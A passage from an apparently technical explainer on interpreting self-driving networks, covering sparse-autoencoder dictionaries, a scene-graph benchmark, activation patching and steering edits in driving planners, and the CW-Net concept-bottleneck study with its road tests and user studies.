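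The choice of layer also matters. In two of the networks Tao and colleagues examined, dictionary entries located roads best at layer 7 of 30, while relations between vehicles were easiest to read at layer 15. If a probe finds a concept at one layer and the dictionary for another layer has no entry for it, the engineer may have picked the wrong layer.

### Single directions or blocks

Concepts can also scatter because they vary in ways that one direction can't capture. A curve in an image can point anywhere from 0 to 360 degrees. When Fel and colleagues re-examined a well-known image classifier, ordinary dictionary entries each covered a narrow slice of these angles. An engineer would find a dozen or more "curve" entries, none of which responds to curves in general. They propose blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on and off together:

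x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the k active blocks

Here D_g holds the b directions of block g, and z_g is a list of b numbers instead of a single score. The encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest lengths ‖z_g‖. The length gives the strength of the concept, and the direction within the block gives which variety of it is present. Suppose a layer with two units produces (3, 4) for a red light and (4, −3) for a green one. Both have length 5, so a block covering both units would register "traffic light" at strength 5 each time, and its direction would give the colour. On the curve data, one block covered all the angles.

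Blocks also take fewer bits to describe. Stating which 64 of 1,024 blocks are active takes log₂ C(1024, 64), or about 340 bits, while stating which 256 of 4,096 separate entries are active takes about 1,380. But every extra direction in a block adds a number to store, so beyond some size, larger blocks no longer shorten the description. Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions were best. Tao and colleagues chose four by the same measure, though four was also the smallest size they tried.

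Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering*, found the same scattering in robot models, where many single entries divide up a range that one block covers, such as the position of the robot's hand. Blocks reduce this scattering but don't eliminate it. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block dictionaries on identical artificial data, changing only the random starting point. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, but many of the curved features split in two in other runs. Unrelated features also shared blocks, with up to three in one block. On real vision networks, most features were spread over several blocks.

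### Giving an entry its name

People tend to choose names that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model entry that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A common automatic grader gives the explanation "fires on the word *stop*" a high score because it covers all the cases where the entry fires, even though it also covers many where the entry doesn't. An entry named "red light" might likewise respond only to lights that hang above the road, and an engineer who looks only at the images that activate it most strongly wouldn't notice. The engineer would need to collect images of all kinds of red lights and count how many the entry misses.

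*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature's name as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the feature and observing the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* and Motzkus and Bernhard's *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) both apply sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models. Features can also be named by starting with a list of concepts and finding the dictionary entry that best fits each one, as Tao and colleagues did to test their dictionaries.

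### Three driving networks against 300 labelled scenes

In November 2026, Tao and colleagues compared seven kinds of dictionary on three driving world models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. These networks learn to predict both how a scene will develop and a path for the car. The researchers trained every kind of dictionary on three layers of each model, once with 800 scenes and once with 68,538.

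To find out what the entries meant, they built scene graphs for 300 front-camera frames from 50 drives in Singapore, Boston, Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. A scene graph lists the objects in a frame and the relations between them, such as "this car is ahead of that one". The benchmark has eleven tasks:

- locating cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights, using one dictionary entry or block for each
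- reading five relations from the whole reconstruction: whether a vehicle is ahead of another, is to its left, is in a given lane, shares a lane with another, or is both ahead and in the same lane
- reading two states from the whole reconstruction: whether a light is red or green, and whether a car is moving

Software produced the labels from maps and other perception networks. People checked some of the graphs before release, but the scores use the unchecked versions, so a low score can mean that the label was wrong. The researchers used 232 frames to choose the best entry for each concept and 66 frames from other drives to score it. They had already looked at those 66 frames during development.

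Their own design, a block dictionary in which each block can also contribute to neighbouring patches, had the highest average R², at 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary sparse autoencoder. This comparison favours blocks, because 64 blocks of four directions give 256 numbers per patch, while 64 single entries give 64. Sharing between neighbours helped with roads, which cover many patches, raising the road score from 0.58 to 0.65 with the smaller training set.

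Changes over time were preserved less well than single frames, with an R² of only 0.56 for the difference between two frames half a second apart. This is a weakness for driving, where a car ahead matters mostly because of how it moves.

### What an F1 of 0.35 means

Across the four kinds of object, the best single blocks in the same design reached a mean F1 of only about 0.35. F1 combines two questions: how much of what the entry marked was correct (precision), and how much of what it should have marked it found (recall). Tao and colleagues count pixels:

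F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the area the entry marks correctly, FP the area it marks wrongly and FN the area it misses. A perfect match scores 1. If an entry marks 1,000 pixels, cars cover 1,000 pixels and the two overlap on 350, then F1 = 700 / (700 + 650 + 650) = 0.35.

Very different entries can get the same score. An entry that covers every car but also marks an area of background nearly four times the cars' area scores about 0.35, as does one that marks only cars but misses almost four-fifths of their area. An auditor could use the first to find frames worth checking, but the second would give false reassurance. Auditors should therefore ask for precision and recall separately.

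The average also conceals large differences between objects. With the smaller training set, the researchers' design scored as follows:

| Object | F1 of the best block | Frames scored |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.65 | 65 |
| Car | 0.32 | 57 |
| Truck or bus | 0.23 | 36 |
| Traffic light | 0.05 | 10 |

The traffic-light score of 0.05 may be so low largely because the grid is coarse. SimWAM divides the image into 12 rows of 21 patches, so on a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels a patch is about 90 pixels square. Suppose a distant light measures 10 by 25 pixels and the block marks the right patch. It covers all 250 pixels of the light but also wrongly marks about 7,850 others, for an F1 of 0.06. A nearer light of 20 by 50 pixels would allow 0.22. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the networks have no traffic-light feature, but it also gives an auditor no reason to think that the dictionary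 has isolated one.

Reading the lights' colour from the whole reconstruction worked only a little better. Averaged over red and green, the readout was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the test had only 17 lights. The benchmark also scores each object only in frames that contain it, so it does not penalise an entry for detecting traffic lights where there are none.

A dictionary that reconstructs a network's activity better doesn't always have entries that are easier to name, so an engineer who chooses by R² alone may pick the less useful one. With the larger training set, one variant of the sparse autoencoder had a slightly lower R² than the ordinary one (0.67 against 0.68), but its best entries located objects much better (0.34 against 0.24).

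### Two collisions avoided in simulation

Tao and colleagues then used their dictionaries to change what the driving models did. They searched the paths that SimWAM had planned for about 75,000 recorded scenes, found some that would have hit another vehicle, and edited blocks that had done well at locating cars or roads.

In one scene, SimWAM planned a path into a box truck. The researchers added a direction within the block that was best at locating cars, which responds mostly to their rear ends. The car then approached about half a second later and missed the truck. Three random directions in the same block did not prevent the collision. However, the researchers had fitted their direction on another scene specifically to slow the car without moving it sideways, and it also worked when they applied it away from the truck. The result is therefore good evidence that this direction affects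 speed, but weak evidence that the block represents "vehicle ahead".

In the other scene, the car was about to hit a UPS truck. The researchers removed a block that was third best at locating roads and tends to be more active when the lane ahead is clear. The car slowed down and took a different line past the truck. Removing the block only around the truck, or only in the rest of the scene, did not prevent the collision. One of three random rotations of the block's contribution also prevented it, so the block's meaning may not have been decisive here either.

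Both edits worked in three runs with different random noise, and the resulting paths passed checks on comfort, direction and staying on the road. But the edits were 10.34 times as large as the layer's entire activation in the first scene and 2.54 times in the second, which probably puts the network in a state it never reaches while driving. The researchers had also selected the scenes and searched through many edits to find ones that worked. Each test covered a single four-second plan without replanning, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react.

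Results from a wider set of cases were more mixed. The chosen edits were tested on 16 planned collisions, eight from SimWAM and eight from a version of DriveLaW. They avoided contact in all three runs in 11 cases, but the car also passed every driving check in all three runs in only six of those.

### Can an auditor get a complete list?

Ideally, an auditor would receive a list of everything the network responds to and check it for gaps and for features that should not be there. No current dictionary provides that. At an R² of 0.75, a dictionary leaves a quarter of the variation in the activations unexplained, and nobody knows what that quarter contains. The benchmark has no labels for pedestrians or physical signs, and its vehicle labels cover only cars, trucks and buses, so a dictionary with no entry for the cyclist in the dusk frame could get the same score as one with a perfect cyclist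 entry.

It is also not enough for a dictionary's entries to look meaningful, because entries with nearly random directions can look meaningful too. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a language model while forcing the directions to stay close to random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for how easily their entries could be explained, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. Nobody has yet shown whether this holds for driving networks, but the check is easy to repeat. An auditor can ask the maker to train one dictionary with near-random directions and several more from different starting points, then disregard any name that fails the comparison.

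An auditor is better off starting from the hazards than from the dictionary. For each hazard in the conditions the car is meant to handle, the auditor can check which entry responds to it, how often that entry misses it, and how often the entry fires when the hazard is absent. If no entry responds, the network may still represent the hazard in a way the dictionary failed to capture, and a probe trained on labelled examples is the better way to find out.

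## Testing whether a feature drives the decision, and changing it

Suppose that on another evening the car does stop at the red light, and a dictionary entry named "red light" is active in the frame. The entry may have caused the stop, or the planner may have been reacting only to the queue of cars that usually forms at a red light. To find out, the engineer has to change the feature inside the network, keep everything else the same and check whether the car still stops.

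Activation patching tests whether a feature drives the decision by replacing the feature's value with one from elsewhere, such as another frame or the average over many frames. Ablation removes a feature by setting it to zero or to its average, and steering increases or decreases its value. Because a network has thousands of features, engineers usually begin with attribution patching, which takes little compute, to estimate which ones are worth testing.

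### Measuring the effect of one feature

Take a planner that stops the car when a score S reaches 0.8. The score depends on two features, z₁ for the red light and z₂ for the queue:

S = min(1, 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂)

In one frame z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, so S = 1 and the car stops. Most frames contain no red light, so the average of z₁ is only 0.2. Activation patching puts in this average and reruns the rest of the network:

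effect of feature i = f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by its average z̄ᵢ)

Without the red-light feature, the score in this frame falls from 1 to 0.6, an effect of 0.4, and the car drives on instead of stopping.

Every such measurement takes a new run of the later layers. As *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out, the cost grows with both the number of components and the number of inputs. For 4,096 dictionary entries and 1,000 frames, it comes to about four million runs. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects for a frame from one backward pass:

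estimated effect of feature i = ∂f/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

In the example, the score is already at its cap, so the estimate is zero and the feature that stopped the car ends up at the bottom of the list. A gradient heat map can leave a red lamp dark in the same way.

Researchers developed both methods in language models and have found large errors of this kind there. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) found that the method can miss important components when attention weights are saturated, like the score above, or when large positive and negative effects cancel out.

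Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the estimate omits roughly ½δᵀHδ. They divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. An engineer can screen all features with little compute, flag the unreliable estimates and correct only those, with one extra backward pass each.

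That correction would still miss the red-light feature, because the curvature at the starting point is also zero. Zhang and Wang also have a version that repeats the calculation at several points between the old value and the new one. With five steps, it would give 0.28 in the example, which is below the true 0.4 but high enough to put the feature on the shortlist.

### When one removal changes nothing

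Now let the queue be longer, so that z₂ = 2. Replacing z₁ with its average leaves S at 1, because the queue alone is enough to stop the car. If the average of z₂ is also 0.2, replacing only z₂ leaves S at 1 too. Replacing both features lowers S to 0.2. An engineer who tests features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the decision.

Grant and colleagues found that removing a single dictionary feature from robot models had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model. Features that respond to similar things should therefore also be tested as a group.

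The direction of patching determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting a value from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the original value was necessary, while putting the normal value into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. With the long queue, the red-light feature is not necessary for the stop. It is sufficient, however, because when the engineer copies z₁ = 3 into a frame of an empty road with a green light, S rises to 1 and the car stops.

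The replacement value also matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that zero is an arbitrary value for an ordinary activation and can push a network far outside its normal range. This is less of a problem for sparse dictionary entries, because each is zero on most inputs. Using an average keeps the network closer to normal, but the average can still represent an impossible scene, such as a traffic light halfway between red and green. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes another option, which is to insert values from many other inputs and average the resulting effects.

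Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of output measure could also change which components seemed important. Recording only whether a car stopped would miss any effect too small to change that outcome, so the engineer should also record continuous quantities, such as braking strength and distance travelled.

### Turning a feature up

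Steering adds a chosen amount to a feature:

zᵢ′ = max(0, zᵢ + αsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the feature's usual variation and α is the strength. *Words in Motion* (2024) used a related method on a model that predicts how road users will move. It took the difference between the model's activations for opposing kinds of motion, then added a scaled version of that difference at run time.

The engineer then has to put the edited feature back into the network. Decoding the whole edited dictionary would also introduce all its reconstruction errors. It is safer to add only the difference to the original activation x, as Tao and colleagues did:

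x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

The direction dᵢ is the feature's dictionary entry. If steering works, the output should change gradually with the steering strength α. An effect that appears only when α is very large may come from breaking the network.

### What else could have caused the change

Any edit disturbs the network, and some layers are fragile enough that almost any disturbance changes the output.

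Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced the output of one block of layers with its average and measured the loss of accuracy. Then they shuffled the entries of that change and applied it in the same place, so that it was exactly the same size but no longer matched what the block had computed.

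In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled change did almost exactly as much damage as the real removal. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real removal did more damage than the shuffled change, by up to 4.2 percentage points. Without the shuffled comparison, a tester could easily have attributed the damage in MambaVision to the content of the blocks. Removing all blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing them separately, so testing blocks one at a time can greatly understate their combined effect.

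For dictionary features, the test needs two baselines, and *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used both. One removes a random feature, which should be about as active as the tested one, since removing a feature that is already zero does nothing. The other passes the activation through the autoencoder unedited, to show how much the reconstruction alone changes the output.

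The effect should also survive retraining the dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of a vision network from different random starting points and paired up the features whose directions agreed best. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from another autoencoder, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, Δ₁ and Δ₂:

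error = Σ‖Δ₂ − Δ₁‖² / Σ‖Δ₁‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. In one setting 12% of pairs passed, in another 41%, and in the third 70%. None passed when the second dictionary had random directions. Two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of the image, so similar directions are not enough to show that they match. If an effect disappears with a new dictionary, the engineer can attribute it only to the original dictionary, not yet to the network.

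Grant and colleagues ran one of the more convincing tests, using a physical robot arm that could react to its own mistakes. They recorded the model's activations during one task and inserted them while the arm was under instructions to do another. The arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they instead made random changes of the same size to the activations, it switched in 0 of 25 trials and 1 of 23.

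They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording. The activations encoded a location, so labelling them "pick up this object" would have been wrong. An engineer who has found a "truck ahead" feature should likewise move the truck to check what the feature represents.

### A planner that already knew where it was going

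*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the first such studies of an end-to-end driving model. The planner takes one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route intent of "straight", "left" or "right". It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, predicts the error of each and picks the one with the lowest predicted error. The researchers trained autoencoders on the vector in which the planner combines its inputs, so their evidence concerns planning more than perception. The vector has 384 dimensions and each autoencoder's dictionary had 384 entries, so no dictionary could list more features than the vector has dimensions.

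Grouping features that tended to be active in the same scenes produced four clusters. Two corresponded to driving straight, one at low speed and one at high speed, and the other two to left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without labels.

But the planner receives the intent as an input, and the researchers had fed it directly into the vector they were analysing. The result shows that the autoencoder kept this information, not that the planner worked out from the street where to go. The overall accuracy is also high largely because most scenes were straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that between 78% and 89% of scenes were straight and that always answering "straight" would have been right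 that often.

To find out how much the image mattered, the researchers ran 9,000 images with every combination of three intents and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided up the variation in the features:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
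| Intent and past motion combined | 16.9% |
| Image combined with one or both of the others | 18.5% |

About two-thirds of the variation was therefore unrelated to the image. These shares depend on the test's design, which gave turns as much weight as straight driving. The intent varies less on ordinary roads, so the image would probably account for more of the variation there. Even so, an auditor who wants to know what information the planner gets from the image should start with a layer closer to the camera.

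The researchers also recorded which features changed when they edited the images. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. If a feature rises when the light turns red and helps cause the stop, raising it by hand should increase braking. They steered features this way and compared the results with the image edits. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

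Some features did control the path well. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. However, it was the best braking feature among 340 candidates, and the researchers ranked and scored the features on the same scenes. It also belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving, so someone who named it from its typical scenes would be unlikely to expect it to brake the car.

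A more direct experiment would combine the two methods. The engineer would change the light from green to red, let the planner stop the car, and then reset only the suspected features to their values from the green-light image. If the car then drives on, the red light affected the decision through those features.

Gagvani and colleagues also tried to improve the planner's choices without changing the planner itself. They trained a small additional network, an adapter, to correct the planner's predicted error for each path, using the dictionary features as input. This reduced the average distance between the chosen path and the recorded one by 3.44%. A control adapter that used the original activations reduced it by 2.74%, and another that used an encoder of the same size, which started from random weights, reduced it by 2.86%.

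Most of the improvement came from having an adapter at all. The original average error was 1.40 metres, so the 3.44% improvement is just under 5 centimetres. The better control reduced the error by 4 centimetres, so the autoencoder accounts for less than 1 centimetre. A difference this small needs to be repeated over several training runs. The evaluation was also open-loop, so it doesn't show whether the adapter would make the car drive better.

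### Removing three features from a planner

In July 2026, Motzkus and Bernhard went further in *Driving the Wrong Way* and changed a planner's choices by removing features. They studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. GTRS scores each candidate path separately on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The autoencoder was placed just before these scores, so this study also concerns planning.

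They used circuit analysis to link features to scores. A circuit, in this sense, is the small set of connections that remains after the weak ones are removed. The procedure had three steps:

1. Estimate every feature's effect on every score with attribution patching.
2. Take twice as many top candidates as the final circuit should contain, and measure their effects exactly by replacing each with its average.
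3. Keep a link only if its effect exceeds a set fraction of the strongest effect on the same score.

A group of features that respond to a car ahead influenced all the scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the planner learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction. This shortcut is plausible but worrying, because a car ahead can also run a red light. However, they computed the circuit from only the ten scenes in which each feature was most active, where its influence is likely to be largest. They also found a sensible pattern, in which the same features affected the collision scores much more strongly for paths that would hit the car ahead.

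In iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features, and there was no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. The planner had apparently learned to ignore it. A car's list of sensors is therefore not evidence that its network uses them, but an auditor can check each sensor by blanking its input. Recorded driving may rarely reward a planner for using the rear view, but a car that changes lanes has to detect traffic approaching from behind.

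For the edit itself, Motzkus and Bernhard chose three GTRS features. Number 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and numbers 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene:

| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder, no edit | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
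| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

This is a large improvement, and an independent scoring program measured it, so it isn't just a rise in the planner's rating of its own output. But adding the autoencoder without any edits had made the planner worse. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, and the gain over that score is 0.069 rather than 0.096.

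The choice of autoencoder also affects the score more than is desirable. With 128 entries instead of 256, the unedited score was 0.418. A dictionary with 1,024 entries, 128 of them active at a time, scored 0.552 without edits, better than the original planner. Removing the three features gives a score only 0.041 higher than that. Small errors in rebuilding the activations can evidently change which path the planner chooses enough to raise or lower the score, so some of the improvement may have little to do with what the three features mean.

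Removing random features would help settle this, but Motzkus and Bernhard report no such comparison. They also don't say whether they chose the features using different scenes from those they scored. They don't name feature 177, so the edit is based on its measured influence rather than an understanding of what it detects.

Some of the gain may simply come from the drop in progress of 0.10, or about 16%, because a car that covers less ground in a few seconds has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road. The researchers themselves describe the edited planner as more conservative. A fair comparison would slightly increase the unedited planner's weight on safety until it makes the same progress as the edited one. If it then scores as well, removing features isn't necessary to get the benefit.

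### Before an edited feature enters a production car

Neither study was designed to justify an edit in a car on the road, and neither comes close to doing so. A maker that wanted to ship an edit would first have to settle every detail, including the feature, the strength and the dictionary, and then test it on drives that weren't used to choose those details. The edited model should beat the original network, the network with an unedited autoencoder, random edits of the same size and a planner that is just more cautious. If it can't beat the cautious planner, the maker should use that planner, which is easier to explain and check.

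Side effects need at least as much testing as the intended gain. The "car ahead" features influenced every score in GTRS, so removing one to fix a traffic-light shortcut could also weaken the response to a stopped car. Engineers should search for scenes in which the feature is active and the original behaviour was right. They should also report each measure separately, because a higher total can hide a loss in one of them, such as progress.

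Average scores can't rule out rare new failures. If an edited model causes no new failures in N independent scenes, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N. With 3,000 scenes, that limit is one in 1,000. If each scene lasts four seconds, a failure rate at that limit would mean a new failure roughly every 67 minutes of driving. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours would take 27 million scenes without a new failure, so the maker has to concentrate testing on situations where the edit is most likely to do harm.

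Closed-loop tests are necessary because other drivers react to what the car does. A more cautious car may brake where the driver behind doesn't expect it. The other vehicles in NAVSIM are recorded, so they can't react. According to Tao and colleagues, its rules count a collision as the car's fault if the car hits something in front or a stopped vehicle, and in some side collisions. An edit that led to the car being hit from behind could therefore still get a good score.

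The maker would also have to treat the edited network as new software and repeat the full set of regression tests, which check that everything that worked before still works. The car may also have to run the autoencoder's encoder on every frame, because a feature's strength varies between frames and engineers can't remove it exactly by changing a few fixed weights. The encoder would then need its own tests for speed, hardware faults and unfamiliar scenes. After the driving network is retrained, feature 177 may mean something else or no longer exist, so engineers would have to repeat the work.

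For most faults, it will be easier to use the feature for diagnosis. If it reveals a false association, the engineer can add training examples that contradict the association, such as cars that run red lights, and retrain. The new network still needs all the usual tests, but it doesn't need an autoencoder in the car. The engineer can check whether the false association has gone by repeating the patching experiment.

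## Making the system decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck starts with named concepts, whereas one of the features removed in *Driving the Wrong Way* was never named. Engineers list concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and train one layer of the network to score each of them. Later layers receive only these scores. If the list leaves out wet roads, a wet road can affect the decision only by changing the score of a listed concept.

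### A decision made from two scores

In symbols, a concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of scores c, and a predictor f turns those scores into the output:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Take an invented planner that compares two paths, stopping and proceeding, and gives each one a reward:

reward = 2 × "approaching stopped vehicle" − "close to another vehicle"

The network scores each path together with the scene, so the two paths can have different concept scores. Say stopping gets (0.8, 0.3) and proceeding gets (0.2, 0.1):

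- stopping: 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3
- proceeding: 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3

The car stops. An engineer who doubts that there is a stopped vehicle can set the first concept to zero for both paths. The rewards become −0.3 and −0.1, and the car proceeds, so this concept was necessary for the stop. Researchers call such a change a concept intervention. It works like activation patching, except that people named the changed quantity before training. If the list of concepts is short, an engineer can also test every concept and every pair.

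*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three measures that researchers use for these models: the accuracy of the final output, the accuracy of the concept scores, and intervenability, which is whether the output improves as people correct more of the scores. Only intervenability tests whether the decision uses the concepts.

### CW-Net, a bottleneck in a real car

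MIT and the robotaxi company Motional put a concept bottleneck called CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) into a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026.

CW-Net explains a planner. The perception network has already done its work by then and passes on a symbolic description of the scene: the car, other road users, the map and the route. The original planner then works in four steps:

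1. A generator proposes several candidate paths.
2. An encoder turns the scene description into a vector.
3. Another encoder combines this vector with each path, which gives one vector zᵢ per path.
4. A reward layer turns each zᵢ into a reward, and the car follows the path with the highest one.

Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward that would explain people's choices. A path therefore gets a high reward when it resembles what a human driver would do.

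CW-Net replaces only the last step. A concept classifier C scores the named concepts for each path, and a new reward layer R′ computes the reward from them:

r′ᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ))

The researchers froze the rest of the planner and trained the two new layers to match the labels for types of driving scenario while also choosing the same paths as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which describes the published version, the training data contained 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene.

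In the preprint's closed-loop simulations on the nuPlan benchmark, the original planner was competitive with the leading entries, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. Adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%. Tomov (2026) reports the same figure in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the published work. He adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so the results are weak evidence about the software Motional runs now.

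The concept scores were much weaker. In the 2024 preprint, the classifier had an average accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% and a recall of 77%. For a concept with exactly that precision and recall, the classifier would catch 77 of 100 real cases and raise about 258 false alarms. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also show classification errors.

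### Three stops on a test track

In the preprint's road tests, an experienced safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher rode in the car on a closed course or private lot. A dashboard showed the detected objects, the planned path and the concept scores as percentages.

In one place the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pickup zone. The driver blamed the zone, but "close to another vehicle" had a high score, and there were parked cars nearby. When the driver steered the car further away from them by hand, the score fell and the car set off.

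This is weaker evidence than it looks. Moving the car also changed its position relative to the pickup zone, and moving the parked cars instead would have separated the two explanations. Kenny and colleagues also ran this test with a variant of CW-Net in which the concept classifier runs alongside the decision without feeding into it, so the classifier's score rose and fell with the stopping but can't have caused it.

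Elsewhere the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before the stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same speed and concept curves. The researchers' measure of distance between the two runs' curves was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 between random events.

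That rules out the cone as the cause, but it doesn't prove that the phantom vehicle was responsible, because some other property of the location could have both raised the concept score and stopped the car. Setting the concept to zero in a replay, as in the invented example, would test this more directly, and CW-Net's design makes that easy.

In the third case, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the reading for "close to cyclist" never reached 1%. As the driver became aware of this, they started the tests from lower speeds.

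The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car's built-in rule-based systems overrode the planner and stopped the car safely, though a bystander would have credited the planner with the stop.

The driver couldn't have learned this from the low score alone, because it would look the same if perception had missed the cyclist, or if the planner had taken the cyclist into account and only the concept classifier had failed. Kenny and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the preprint that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists. The display gave the driver a reason to be careful, but engineers had to find the fault by other means.

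### What people learned from the display

The preprint's online study tested 120 people on the same three cases. One group saw CW-Net's explanation and a control group saw a generic one. Both then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference of 1.58 standard deviations. But CW-Net's explanation gave a different cause from the driver's, so the study may mostly have measured whether people believe an explanation they have just read.

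In the published version, the researchers address the more useful question of whether people can predict what the car will do. According to The Rundown, nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts took part in one online study. A separate study of situational awareness, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared concept explanations with information on speed and steering. The researchers reported better predictions, including during surprising events in the 99-person study.

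Tomov writes that the team collected data on public roads around Las Vegas as well as on the track. The Rundown adds that a person drove the car manually in the public-road recordings, so they don't show how CW-Net performs when it controls a car in traffic. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept tested on one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. Nobody has shown that the display prevents crashes. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, which is a serious limit for a safety driver, who may have only a few seconds to take over, but much less of one for an engineer reviewing a recording.

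### Where causal faithfulness holds

MIT News quotes Kenny as calling CW-Net "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the car can show which one.

The main design guarantees part of this by construction. The reward layer receives only concept scores, so two paths with identical scores must get identical rewards. The guarantee doesn't cover how the system gets from the image to the list of objects, or from that list to the concept scores. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can report that a scene resembles "approaching stopped vehicle" but not why the network rates it as similar. To trace the phantom vehicle to its source, an engineer would still need edited inputs, probes or attribution maps.

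Even with the scores in view, a person can easily misread how they led to the decision. The planner compares paths, but the dashboard in the test car showed the scores for the chosen path only. Under the same invented reward rule, suppose stopping still scores (0.8, 0.3) but proceeding scores (0.8, 0.9), because driving on would bring the car close to another vehicle. The rewards are 1.3 for stopping and 0.7 for proceeding, so the car stops. The dashboard shows "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80% and "close to another vehicle" at 30%, and almost everyone would name the first as the reason. But that score is the same for both paths, so it doesn't affect the choice. With it set to zero for both, stopping still has the higher reward, −0.3 against −0.9. A better display would show how much each concept contributed to the gap between the chosen path and the runner-up.

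*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the output of CW-Net's design depends on the concepts that are present, using two simulated tasks. Julie Shah of MIT co-authored both this study and the CW-Net study. The first task was a racing game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", one of which was always present. In the second, an aircraft followed a lead aircraft, and two of four concepts were always present. The researchers swapped concept scores between matched inputs, one concept or one pair of opposite concepts at a time, and recorded how much the output changed.

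| | Racing game | Aircraft control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of CW-Net's concept scores | 90.0% | 91.2% and 98.2% for the two pairs |
| Share of the effect carried by the concepts present | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Share if the effect were spread evenly over all concepts | 33.3% | 50.0% |

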